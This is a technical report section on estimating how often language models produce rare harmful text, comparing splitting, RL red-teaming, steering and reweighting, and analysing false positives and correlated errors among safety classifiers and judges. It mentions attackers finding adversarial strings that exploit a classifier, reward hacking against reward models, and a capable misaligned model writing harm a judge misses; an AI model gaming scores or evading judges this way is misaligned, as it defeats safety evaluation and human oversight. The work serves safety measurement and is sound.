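Reinforcement learning can produce texts that a correct splitting run would practically never collect. The standard objective for red-teaming is

average score − λ × (divergence from the reference distribution),

where the divergence measures how far the attacker's output has moved from that of a reference model. Lee and colleagues add this penalty to keep the prompts close to natural language. For a fixed λ, the distribution that maximises the objective gives a text x a probability proportional to

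p(x) × e^(s(x)/λ),

where p(x) is its reference probability and s(x) its score. A text therefore gains from every increase in its score, whereas splitting ignores how far a text exceeds the final level.

The next table shows the effect on adversarial strings, assuming that they score 0.9999 and have a total reference probability of 10⁻⁷⁰, while fluent false positives score 0.95 and have a total reference probability of 10⁻⁶. The scores are invented. The first probability follows the earlier calculation for adversarial strings, and the second follows the running example.

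| Method | Advantage of an adversarial string from its higher score | Adversarial strings per fluent false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct splitting | 1 | 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.01 | 150 | 10⁻⁶² |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.0001 | 5 × 10²¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁵² |

With a strong enough penalty, perfect training would find almost no adversarial strings either. They would make up most of what it finds only if λ fell below about 0.0003. Lee and colleagues similarly say that if their reward gave much more weight to the toxicity score, the attacker would probably find prompts that exploit the classifier and have low probability under the reference model.

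In practice, training often does not reach the ideal distribution. In the experiments, the simple algorithm REINFORCE ended up writing nearly the same prompt every time. Llama-Guard classified 98% of REINFORCE's prompts as successful against Gemma-2b-it, the model it had trained against, but none as successful against nine of ten other models. A single splitting run can also end with one dominant lineage, but other runs compensate for this on average, whereas nothing in REINFORCE does.

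A further stage of the GFlowNet method deliberately departs from the reference distribution. Lee and colleagues collect all prompts with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100, then train a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them equally. Two of the printed prompts have log-probabilities of about −26 and −88. The first is about 5 × 10²⁶ times as probable as the second under the reference model, but this stage would weight them equally. This helps an attacker find varied prompts, but it removes the information needed to estimate how common they are. Eshra and colleagues make the general point that red-teaming that shifts the distribution towards successful prompts "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation".

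That interpretation holds only if splitting samples from the right distribution. Parulekar and Liu, who split on internal activations, note that their method has the usual guarantee only to the extent that their fitted distribution matches the real activations.

Fluent false positives remain a problem for both approaches. If a crime story and a harmful text both score 0.95, reinforcement learning and splitting both preserve the ratio of their reference probabilities. In the running example, that leaves about 110 harmless texts for every harmful one. Reinforcement learning could improve on this if harmful texts scored higher. With λ = 0.01, scores of 0.99 for harmful texts and 0.95 for harmless ones would raise precision from 0.9% to 33%. Swapping the two scores would lower it to 0.02%.

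The refusals that Lee and colleagues found are of this fluent kind, and models often refuse harmful requests. A splitting run guided by the same RoBERTa classifier could therefore collect refusals even if the sampler worked correctly. The experiment does not show how often this would happen, because training the attacker changed how common each type of prompt was.

Researchers would need a separate judgement of texts at several levels to measure how precision changes during a run. Lee and colleagues report the number and diversity of their prompts in each range of toxicity scores. Liu and colleagues give the probability of exceeding each of four thresholds. Neither breakdown gives the share of texts that are truly harmful. Raising the level from 0.7 to 0.95 would remove three of the refusals among Lee and colleagues' four examples but keep the one that scored 0.96.

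## Detecting that high scores no longer mean harm

A splitting run can save its batch of texts at every level. Before paying anyone to read them, an analyst can run automatic checks on these batches to see whether higher-scoring texts are still more harmful.

### Agreement with an outside classifier

An outside classifier is one that was not used in the resampling. The analyst applies it to each saved batch with a fixed cutoff and counts how often its label matches the guiding classifier's. The table shows invented results for the last four of the six levels in the running example, with a cutoff of 0.5 for both classifiers.

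| Probability of reaching the level | Median guiding score | Share the guiding classifier flags | Share the outside classifier flags | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.12 | 4% | 5% | 92% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.42 | 40% | 8% | 62% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.88 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.97 | 100% | 12% | 12% |

The 92% agreement is uninformative because both classifiers label most texts at that level harmless. In the last two rows, the guiding classifier flags every text, so agreement is the share that the outside classifier also flags. This share halves while the guiding score keeps rising, which is a warning that high scores no longer mean harm. If the run had reached real harm, the share would have risen towards the outside classifier's recall.

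The share also limits the precision. An outside classifier with recall r at some level flags at least precision × r of the texts there, so

precision ≤ share flagged / r.

If r is at least 0.8, the precision at the final level is at most 15%. There is no matching lower limit, because all the flagged texts could be harmless. In the running example, both classifiers flag about 240 of the 2,018 final texts, and at most 18 of them are harmful.

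The limit fails if the outside classifier uses a narrower definition of harm. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges and found a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges that look for compliance with a request differed systematically from those that sort text into categories of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that how much judges disagree depends on the safety criterion. A low share may therefore mean only that the two classifiers measure different things.

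The outside classifier must also stay outside. An analyst who repeats the run until both classifiers agree is selecting texts that fool both.

### When two classifiers share an error

The main objection to this check is that an outside classifier trained on similar data may misjudge the same texts. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If the outside classifier flags a share f of the harmless texts at the final level, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by r/f, and a missing flag multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f).

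Suppose r is 0.9. If the classifiers rarely share errors and f is 0.001, a flag raises the probability of harm in the running example from 0.9% to 89%. If they often share errors and f is 0.5, a flag is weak evidence of harm and raises the probability only to 1.6%. The absence of a flag is still fairly strong evidence against harm, because it divides the odds of harm by five.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models share many errors, though most concern general-purpose models acting as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers, including pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested judges on whether one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used them to check labels for online shopping. All three works calculate the average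 correlation ρ between the judges' errors and convert it to an effective number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number.

| Source | Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models, two prompts each | Safety pairs | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Safety pairs | 0.60 | 1.4 |
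| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | Language inference | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | Shopping data | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, yet their majority vote was right on 68% of the safety pairs, slightly less than their average individual accuracy of 71%. Choosing another developer therefore does not guarantee different errors. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

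Some pairs of models overlap less than others. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often on wrong answers if they share a developer or an architecture, or if both are accurate. On a general benchmark, Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. A classifier very different from the guiding one may therefore be the better outside check, if it is accurate enough to recognise harm.

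Mistakes in the reference labels can inflate these figures, because two models that are both right then count as wrong together. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of a guard model's apparent errors to ambiguous or doubtful labels. Randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, but consistently biased labels could change it more.

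*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes the case most like a splitting run, because one judge had already given every answer a high score. Four other classifiers then rated a balanced set of answers that people had labelled harmful or harmless. Three of the four were between 51% and 59% accurate overall. Their accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on answers that all the other classifiers had misjudged, but it would not have changed if the classifiers' errors were independent. Shared origins may explain part of this, since two of the four were Llama Guard 3 and Aegis Guard, and *ThinkGuard* (2025) notes that Aegis Guard builds on Llama Guard and behaves much like it.

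Such low accuracy also weakens disagreement as evidence. An accuracy of 55% on a balanced set means r exceeds f by only 0.1. If r is 0.6 and f is 0.5, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 1.2 and a missing flag multiplies them by 0.8, so neither changes the odds much. Disagreement is strong evidence only if the outside classifier can still recognise harm among texts that the guiding classifier has selected, which a benchmark of ordinary texts does not test.

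The verdicts alone also don't show how far the errors overlap. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where a biased group of judges already favoured the wrong answer. As they reversed more labels, the correlation between votes on the remaining pairs fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent even though majority decisions had become less reliable.

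### Log-probability per token

The next check is for improbable strings. The analyst divides each text's log-probability under the reference distribution by its number of tokens and compares the result with the same figure for ordinary samples of similar length. A much lower value suggests a faulty sampler, such as one that ignores the language model's probabilities.

A small drop in average log-probability is normal. If a correct sampler draws texts from a set with total probability P, their average surprisal (negative log-probability) equals the entropy of the distribution within that set plus ln(1/P). For P = 10⁻⁶, the second term is 13.8 nats, or 0.14 nats per token in a 100-token text. If ordinary text averages 3 nats per token and the selected texts are equally varied, they should average about 3.14, and an average of 12 would indicate a fault.

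Grammatical sentences can differ by much more than 0.14. Among the attack prompts that Lee and colleagues print, a request for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy averages 2.6 nats per word, while an odd but grammatical prompt about extracting chemicals from THC mixtures averages 5.5. A single strange token of 15 nats raises the average of a 100-token text by only 0.12, so the analyst should also compare the least probable token in each text.

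Fluent false positives pass this check. Hong and colleagues list four replies from Llama-2-7b-chat as examples of successful red-teaming. In one, which their classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, the model politely tells a user that they are a language model and so cannot become a doctor. Another, rated 51%, denies that college football is a real activity. Both replies are wrong, but they are fluent and hardly toxic.

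### Repetition and compression

Loops can be highly probable, so they need a separate check. The analyst can use a repetition score like the one in RARETRAP, or the compression ratio, which is a text's compressed size divided by its original size. A text that repeats one sentence a hundred times has a high repetition score and a low compression ratio.

Similar measures work across a batch. Hong and colleagues use SelfBLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the others, and the distance between sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. They calculate both separately for the prompts above each toxicity threshold. Splitting also needs separate calculations for each level, because variety among texts at a low level doesn't show that the texts at the top are varied.

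These measures can flag coherent text as degenerate and can miss false positives. Poems, computer code and lists are repetitive without being degenerate, and a harmful text may repeat a threat many times. Short texts compress poorly whatever they contain, so they must be compared with ordinary samples of the same length. A batch of 2,000 different crime stories would look varied even if none is harmful.

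### Counting the surviving lineages

To count lineages, the analyst gives each initial text an identifier, passes it on to every copy and counts the distinct identifiers at each level. This count doesn't show whether one lineage dominates. If one lineage supplies 900 of 1,000 texts and a hundred others supply one each, the count is 101. A better measure is the effective number of lineages, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In this example it is about 1.2.

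A low number means the other checks rest on little evidence. If the outside classifier flags 12% of 2,018 independent texts, the standard error of that share is 0.7 percentage points. If the texts contain only as much information as five independent ones, the standard error is about 15 points.

The count can also understate how many texts are independent, because a text that the model has rewritten from its first token is a fresh draw but keeps its ancestor's identifier. The analyst can allow for this by recording how much of the original text each descendant retains.

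A high count of surviving lineages does not show that the run has found every kind of harmful text. Hundreds of crime-story lineages may survive after the last technical explanation has disappeared, and the count does not record that loss. It also does not distinguish harmful lineages from harmless ones.

### Rewording the texts

A score that depends on particular words should fall when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. To test for this, the analyst has a language model paraphrase each text, discards paraphrases that change the meaning, and scores the rest with the guiding classifier.

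In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) counted how often at least one paraphrase of a text moved a guard model's score across the cutoff. Across six guard models, this happened for 36% to 75% of the texts a guard had confidently rated unsafe and less than 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. Some of the unsafe groups were probably small, since one of the reported rates, 35.71%, is 5 in 14, rounded.

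Counting texts with at least one paraphrase that crosses the cutoff exaggerates instability when each text has many paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of crossing, about 40% of texts with ten paraphrases will be counted. The average change in score avoids this problem. Paraphrases of harmful texts normally score somewhat lower than the originals too, because splitting favours wordings that happen to score high, so the fair comparison is with known harmful texts that started from similar scores.

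The safety score may change because the paraphrase changed the meaning. One pair in the paper turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which does not mean quite the same thing, and the score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to filter the paraphrases and tested it on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, 64% were close enough in meaning. Keeping only the pairs it accepted most confidently raised this to 92%, but it then found only 6.5% of the suitable pairs.

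A score that stays stable when a text is reworded can also be wrong. A classifier that mistakes condemnation of hate for hate may make that mistake however the text is worded. Pinneri and Louizos found that one way of training guard models for consistency reduced verdict changes partly by pushing all scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell slightly.

### A control run

A control run tests the estimate instead of the individual samples. The analyst repeats the procedure on a reference distribution believed to contain almost no harm, with the same classifier, final level and sampler settings. Nearly all of the control's exceedance probability should then be false-positive mass. The reasoning follows from the identity for the exceedance probability, which gives

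target estimate − control estimate = difference in harmful mass above the level + difference in false-positive mass,

apart from sampling error.

Suppose the target run gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ and the control gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, each with a relative standard error of 20%. The difference is 10⁻⁷. Its standard error is

√[(2.0 × 10⁻⁷)² + (1.8 × 10⁻⁷)²] ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷,

nearly three times the difference itself, so the comparison has not shown any harm. It has not ruled harm out either. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁷, and its upper end is 63 times the true probability in the running example.

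More computation would help only up to a point. In the running example, harmful text above the final level has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁹. Each run would need a relative error of about 0.3% for a difference that small to equal two standard errors, and that would take roughly 4,000 times as many samples. The two false-positive masses would also have to match to well within 1%.

Such a match is unlikely, because changing the distribution to remove harm usually changes the harmless text too. A control made up of answers to cookery questions will contain few crime stories. Its false-positive mass might be 10⁻⁷, and the analyst could mistake the remaining 9 × 10⁻⁷ for harm. A version of the model with more safety training would be closer in topic, but it would refuse more often. Some classifiers give high scores to refusals that repeat a violent request, so the control estimate could exceed the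 target's even if the target contained more harm.

Filtering the harmful texts out of the target's own output requires a classifier that can recognise them. Using the guiding classifier for this would also remove the false positives that the control is supposed to measure.

It is also hard to confirm that a control is harmless. Showing with 95% confidence that its probability of harm is below 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million texts, all correctly judged harmless. Any harm left in the control makes the difference between the target and the control too small.

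An analyst could use a control with known harm to test whether the checks correctly identify a successful run. Xun and colleagues provide 21 tasks that could serve this purpose, all on the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each task covers a behaviour with probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ and includes exact samples from a collection of one billion labelled responses. The analyst could guide splitting with an imperfect score for one of these behaviours, then see which checks separate the correct samples from the false positives. However, the samples are exact only relative to the labels, and even the rarest behaviour is a thousand times as common as harm in the running example.

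## Combining classifiers and separating the guiding score from the definition of harm

Automatic checks can reveal that a run has collected false positives, but they do not correct its estimate. One possible correction is to guide the run with several classifiers, so that a harmless text reaches the final level only if all of them wrongly score it as harmful. A more thorough correction is to use the classifier only for resampling and have a separate judge decide which texts count as harmful.

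### Rules for combining scores

Suppose the guiding classifier scores a harmless crime story 0.98 and usable instructions for causing harm 0.90. An added classifier scores them 0.30 and 0.86. The table shows the combined scores under three common rules.

| Rule | Crime story | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding classifier alone | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.86 |
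| Mean minus three standard deviations | −0.38 | 0.82 |

All three rules rank the instructions above the crime story. With two classifiers, the standard deviation is half the difference between their scores, so subtracting it once from the mean gives the minimum. Subtracting more than one standard deviation makes the combined score fall when the higher of the two scores rises. For example, if the guiding classifier's score for the instructions rose from 0.90 to 1.00, the score in the last row would fall from 0.82 to 0.72, because the gap between the two scores would widen.

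One classifier's confident error can dominate the mean score, especially on the logit scale, where scores have no upper limit. A crime story with logits of 15 and −3 averages 6, so it ranks above harmful instructions with logits of 5 and 4, which average 4.5. Replacing each score by its rank among ordinary texts puts the classifiers on a common scale, but with a million ordinary texts, all scores above the highest of them get the same rank.

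### What agreement does to precision

Under the minimum rule, a text reaches the final level only if both classifiers score it that high. In the running example, whose numbers are invented, the probability that a text is harmful and passes the guiding classifier is 9 × 10⁻⁹, and the probability that it is harmless and passes is 10⁻⁶. If the added classifier keeps 90% of the harmful text that passes the guiding one, the two together keep 81% of all harmful text, and the probability that a text is harmful and passes both is 8.1 × 10⁻⁹. The gain in precision depends on how many of the guiding classifier's false positives also pass the added one.

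| False positives that the added classifier also passes | Exceedance probability | Precision | Estimate divided by true probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added classifier | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9% | 101 |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6% | 51 |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5% | 11 |
| 2% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 29% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 89% | 0.9 |

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary text would produce the result in the last row only if its errors were independent of the guiding classifier's. Researchers have found that judges' errors overlap, so the rows above it are more plausible.

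An analyst can use the added classifier to filter samples after the run or to guide the run. In the 2% case, precision is 29% either way. Filtering the 2,018 final-level samples leaves about 56 texts, of which 16 are harmful. Guiding a batch of 20,000 with the minimum of the classifiers' scores takes eight rounds instead of six and ends with about 5,600 texts, of which 1,600 are harmful, although many of these share ancestors.

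Adding classifiers stops helping once the remaining false positives fool all of them. Suppose 1% of the original false positives fool every classifier, and each added classifier flags about 1% of the others. If every classifier, including the first, flags 90% of the harmful text that reaches it, precision is 29% with two classifiers, 42% with three and 40% with four. The fourth removes almost no false positives but loses a tenth of the remaining harmful text, so the ensemble misses 34% of all harmful text.

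Researchers first tested such ensembles on reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty. The minimum and the penalised mean nearly eliminated reward hacking when used to pick the best of many sampled answers. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced reward hacking, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human preferences, so they could not measure that model's own mistakes.

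Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but some reward hacking survived in both cases because all the members made similar errors. The correlated errors that Hossain and colleagues (2026) and Kohli (2026) measured suggest that newer models have the same problem.

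### Letting a judge define the event

The minimum rule uses the same scores to find texts and to define harm. If a judge defines harm instead, a splitting run can still use the classifier's score to find texts. Divide the range of scores into bands, with the levels as boundaries. Every text falls into exactly one band, so

P(H) = Σ P(score in band b) × P(H | score in band b),

where the sum runs over all bands. A splitting run supplies both the band probabilities and texts to judge. The texts that it discards in the first round have a total probability of 0.9, those from the second round 0.09, and so on, and the final-level samples form the top band. The estimate is then the sum, over all bands, of

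estimated probability of the band × share of its sampled texts that the judge calls harmful.

When the guiding score is separate from the definition of harm, a poor score increases the variance of the estimate but does not bias it, as in Bréhier and Lelièvre's algorithm. This holds provided the levels are fixed in advance, the sampler is correct, and an error-free judge reads a random sample from every band.

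That variance can be very large. Suppose the missed mass in the running example, 10⁻⁹, all lies in one band, and the judge reads all of the roughly 18,000 texts that the run discards there. If we treat the texts as independent, the standard error from that band is about √(πm/n), where π is the band's probability, m the harmful mass in it and n the number of texts judged. The last column of the table is for a judge that finds all harmful texts but flags one harmless text in 10,000.

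| Probability of the band | Missed harmful texts found, on average | Standard error divided by probability of harm | Judge's false-positive mass divided by probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00002 | 22 | 9,000 |
| 0.09 | 0.0002 | 7.1 | 900 |
| 0.009 | 0.002 | 2.2 | 90 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

If the missed harm is in the lowest band, only one run in 50,000 finds any. That run adds 0.9/18,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, to its estimate, which makes the estimate about 5,000 times too high. The estimates from all the other runs omit this harm. If the missed harm scores just below the final level, the judge finds about two harmful texts per run.

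The fallible judge's errors in the lowest band alone add 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ = 9 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, which is 9,000 times the probability of harm. Reporting the exceedance probability was wrong by a factor of only 101. A judge accurate enough for most purposes can therefore make the estimate much worse if it is used on every band.

If the judge finds every harmful text, then including a band reduces the bias only if the judge's false-positive rate there is lower than the fraction of the band's text that is harmful. Judging only the final-level samples gives an estimate of 9.1 × 10⁻⁹, 9% too low. If all the missed harm lies in the next band down, including that band gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, 10% too high. Including every band gives about 10⁻⁴. An analyst doesn't know where the missed harm lies, so leaving out the lower bands means assuming that they contain little of it.

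A false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ is also optimistic for final-level samples, because one classifier has already wrongly flagged the harmless ones. A judge that reads only these samples is in effect one more classifier in the ensemble. If it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless samples and correctly flags 90% of the harmful ones, the estimate is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, the same as under the minimum rule.

A judge can be much slower and more careful than the guiding classifier because it reads far fewer samples. With ten attempted changes per copy, a run of six rounds needs about a million scores from the guiding classifier, but the judge has to read only about 2,000 final-level samples, which a large model or a panel of people could manage.

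### Splitting on an approximate score

Engineers face a similar problem when the true score takes a long time to compute. Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2023), in *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting*, study failures that depend on the numerical solution of a physical equation. They run splitting on a cheap approximation and calculate the true score for only a few samples:

1. Raise the level on the cheap score and record Z, the estimated probability of reaching it.
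2. Draw one sample from the batch and compute its true score.
3. Use the result to improve the cheap score, then repeat from step 1.
4. Once enough samples have turned out to be real failures, start the estimate. Each later sample counts as Z if it is a real failure and as 0 otherwise, and the estimate is the average of these values.

Until it begins the estimate, the method favours samples for which the low-compute score may be badly wrong, since they are the most informative. The estimate is unbiased in an idealised version with exact sampling, but Cérou and colleagues expect a small bias in practice, roughly proportional to one over the batch size.

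The method works only if every real failure has an approximate score S above the level. To ensure this, Cérou and colleagues require a bound E on the error of S for each sample, so that the true score lies between S − E and S + E. The level stops rising before it excludes any sample whose S + E exceeds the final threshold. It also stops when too few of the samples above it would remain there if their true scores were S − E.

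That second condition limits the number of computationally intensive calculations, which is roughly Z divided by the probability of a real failure. If a judge replaces the true score, the ratio in the running example is 1.009 × 10⁻⁶ / (9 × 10⁻⁹), so the judge would have to evaluate about 112 final-level samples for each harmful one it found.

Cérou and colleagues also warn that the ordinary splitting estimate based on the low-compute score can be highly biased, even when that score converges to the true one everywhere. Rare-event probabilities are very sensitive to small shifts in the score. For example, if the exceedance probability falls tenfold for every 0.05 increase in the level, a uniform error of 0.05 changes the estimate by a factor of ten.

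Their test problems include events with probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. They report that the limit on the level kept the search out of misleading regions far from the real failures.

Harm classifiers do not come with such error bounds, and a valid bound might be too large to be useful. Suppose a calm technical explanation scores 0.01 but could be harmful enough to deserve a 1. E must then be 0.99 for that text, and the level could never rise above 0.01. An analyst can imitate the method by stopping the run early and judging more texts, but cannot guarantee that no harmful text scores below the level.

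### Sampling from an altered model

Another way to find harmful text, besides using a classifier's score, is to alter the model, as Angell and colleagues do in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They calculate the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, then partly remove this direction from the activations as the model writes, which makes it refuse less often. They can also blend the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens.

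The estimate is the average of a value computed for each text sampled from the altered model. If the judge labels a text harmful, the value is the text's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. Otherwise, the value is 0. No graded harm score guides the sampling, although choosing the altered model's settings requires some harmful answers.

Before estimating anything, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. A judge based on a small language model gave each answer one of five scores, and they counted the top two scores as harmful. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the false-positive rate that would produce the same result if no answer were harmful and the judge's errors were spread evenly.

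| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with any harmful answer among 10,000 | False-positive rate that would explain the 10,000-answer result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 5 in 10,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 3 in 100,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 2 in 100,000 |

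The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is quite accurate on ordinary refusals. If its false-positive rate were the same for every model, that rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000. False positives could then explain only a small part of the results for Llama and Qwen. But they could explain everything the judge flagged for Olmo, and 2 in 100,000 is still 2,000 times the probability of harm in the running example.

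The comparison between the weighted estimates and plain sampling left out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain samples was harmful. Some estimates are far too small to confirm with that many samples. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5.0 × 10⁻¹², and rewording the question raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

Judge errors may not show up in such low estimates. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2 in 100,000 refusals. The estimates from an unbiased method must then average at least about 2 × 10⁻⁵ over many runs. But a run of 1,000 samples would usually contain no wrongly flagged refusal, so most runs would give a much lower estimate, and a few would give one that is much too high because of a single refusal.

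In a separate test, Angell and colleagues estimated how often two models flatter users or invent facts. GPT-OSS-120B scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted only if both scores were at least 50. This minimum rule excludes garbled text, which strong steering can produce. However, GPT-OSS-120B was explicitly told to ignore whether an answer is correct when scoring coherence, so fluent false positives still pass.

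Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could write harmful text that a judge misses. The reweighting cannot correct for either problem because it treats the judge's verdict as correct.

### Why a guide needs recall

Iterative unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, also samples from an altered model and reweights the texts. It changes the model's weights through training, and it doesn't need examples of the event to do so. Each training step raises

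surrogate score − λ × (divergence from the original model).

The surrogate signal should rise as the event becomes more likely. The divergence term keeps the altered model from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event. The method adjusts λ during training according to how uneven the weights are. A separate yes-or-no test defines the event in the final estimate.

Yang and colleagues argue that the surrogate needs high recall, while high precision is optional. Their formula for the relative variance shows why:

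[(1 − r) + χ²] / (N × r),

where N is the number of samples, r is the share in which the event occurs, and χ² measures how unevenly the altered model represents the different ways it can occur. False positives lower r. If the altered model represents harmful texts in the right proportions, so that χ² is 0, then 10,000 samples give a relative error of 10% at r = 0.9% and 1.6% at r = 29%. Low precision is therefore expensive but tolerable.

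Low recall is more dangerous. Suppose 10% of harmful text uses coded language that the surrogate ignores. Suppose also that half of the altered model's texts are harmful, but only one in 100,000 of those is coded. About 95% of runs with 10,000 samples would then contain no coded text and give an estimate 10% too low. The other runs would give nearly three times the true value. In most runs the weights would look steady and would not reveal that coded texts were missing.

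The same reasoning applies to a classifier that guides splitting. If an accurate judge checks the results, a classifier that mistakes condemnation of hate for hate wastes samples, but one that misses coded hate can cause the run to miss part of the event. It may therefore be better to guide the run with the maximum of several classifiers' scores, which keeps a text if any of them scores it highly, and let the judge remove the false positives.

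For some events, a high-recall surrogate is easy to find. An agent that gains unauthorised permissions and deletes data must issue a delete command, so a surrogate can look for that command and leave the final test to reject harmless deletions. A surrogate for harmful text is harder to find because no single word or action is common to all such text.

Yang and colleagues tested their method mostly on whether a particular token appears in a text. They could calculate accurate reference values by adding up the token's probability at each position, even in texts where it never appeared. Across 80 settings with events rarer than 10⁻⁷, plain sampling required a median of about 5,700 times as much computation as their method, including training. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value.

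The gains were much smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens all had to appear, in any order, computation fell by a factor of 11 at most. Those events were also more common, which explains part of the difference.

Another test used a profanity classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word and ignores word order. The method usually needed fewer samples than plain sampling to estimate how often the classifier's output exceeded a threshold. But the classifier also defined the event being estimated, so the test could not measure the classifier's errors.

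### When the only signal is yes or no

Xun and colleagues argue that most behaviours of interest are binary (for example, an agent either tries to hack a website or does not) and that a graded signal requires careful design for each behaviour. In *PosteriorBench*, they therefore gave each method only a yes-or-no label for every sampled answer and left out methods that need a continuous score. They did not test iterative unalignment.

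The aim was to build a sampler that produces the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers, in the same proportions as the original model's examples. No method did this accurately with few model calls. Prompting and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 calls. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving and caught up after about a million calls, but it required first finding those examples by plain sampling.

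The table shows what this means for estimation in one of the tasks, where the behaviour is profanity in answers to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged" and has a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true examples to the sampler's, capped at 50. It mainly penalises a sampler for leaving out kinds of answer that the model gives. The last column gives the number of samples needed for reweighting, which is roughly e raised to this divergence by a rule of thumb that Cérou and colleagues use.

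| Sampler | Model calls to build it | Mismatch | Profane answers needed for reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | about 20 |
| Best of several prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | about 10¹¹ |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | more than 10²¹ |

The fine-tuned sampler is accurate enough for reweighting, but building it took more computation than the estimate justifies. Plain sampling with 3.7 million answers would find about 200 profane ones and give the probability to within 7%. At a probability of 10⁻⁸, the same number of samples would probably contain no example to learn from. A graded score is therefore still useful for very rare events, even if it is a poor definition of them.

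The steered model's printed answer is gibberish that happens to contain a profane word. It counts as a correct example because the label is a simple search for that word. A yes-or-no judge does not prevent nonsense, and only the importance weights show that the original model would almost never write this answer. Angell and colleagues mix a sampler with the original model, which reduced the mismatch for every method Xun and colleagues tried it with.

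The experiments also tested two behaviours that need a language model as judge: direct encouragement to commit suicide, with an estimated probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, and a false claim to have a body, with 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. Every method did worse than on the main tasks, partly because the answers were longer. The judge also supplied the reference examples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, false positives would make up about 45% of the examples of encouragement to suicide and 12% of the false claims to have a body. A perfectly accurate sampler would reproduce these false positives in the same proportions.

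## Human labelling of the final samples

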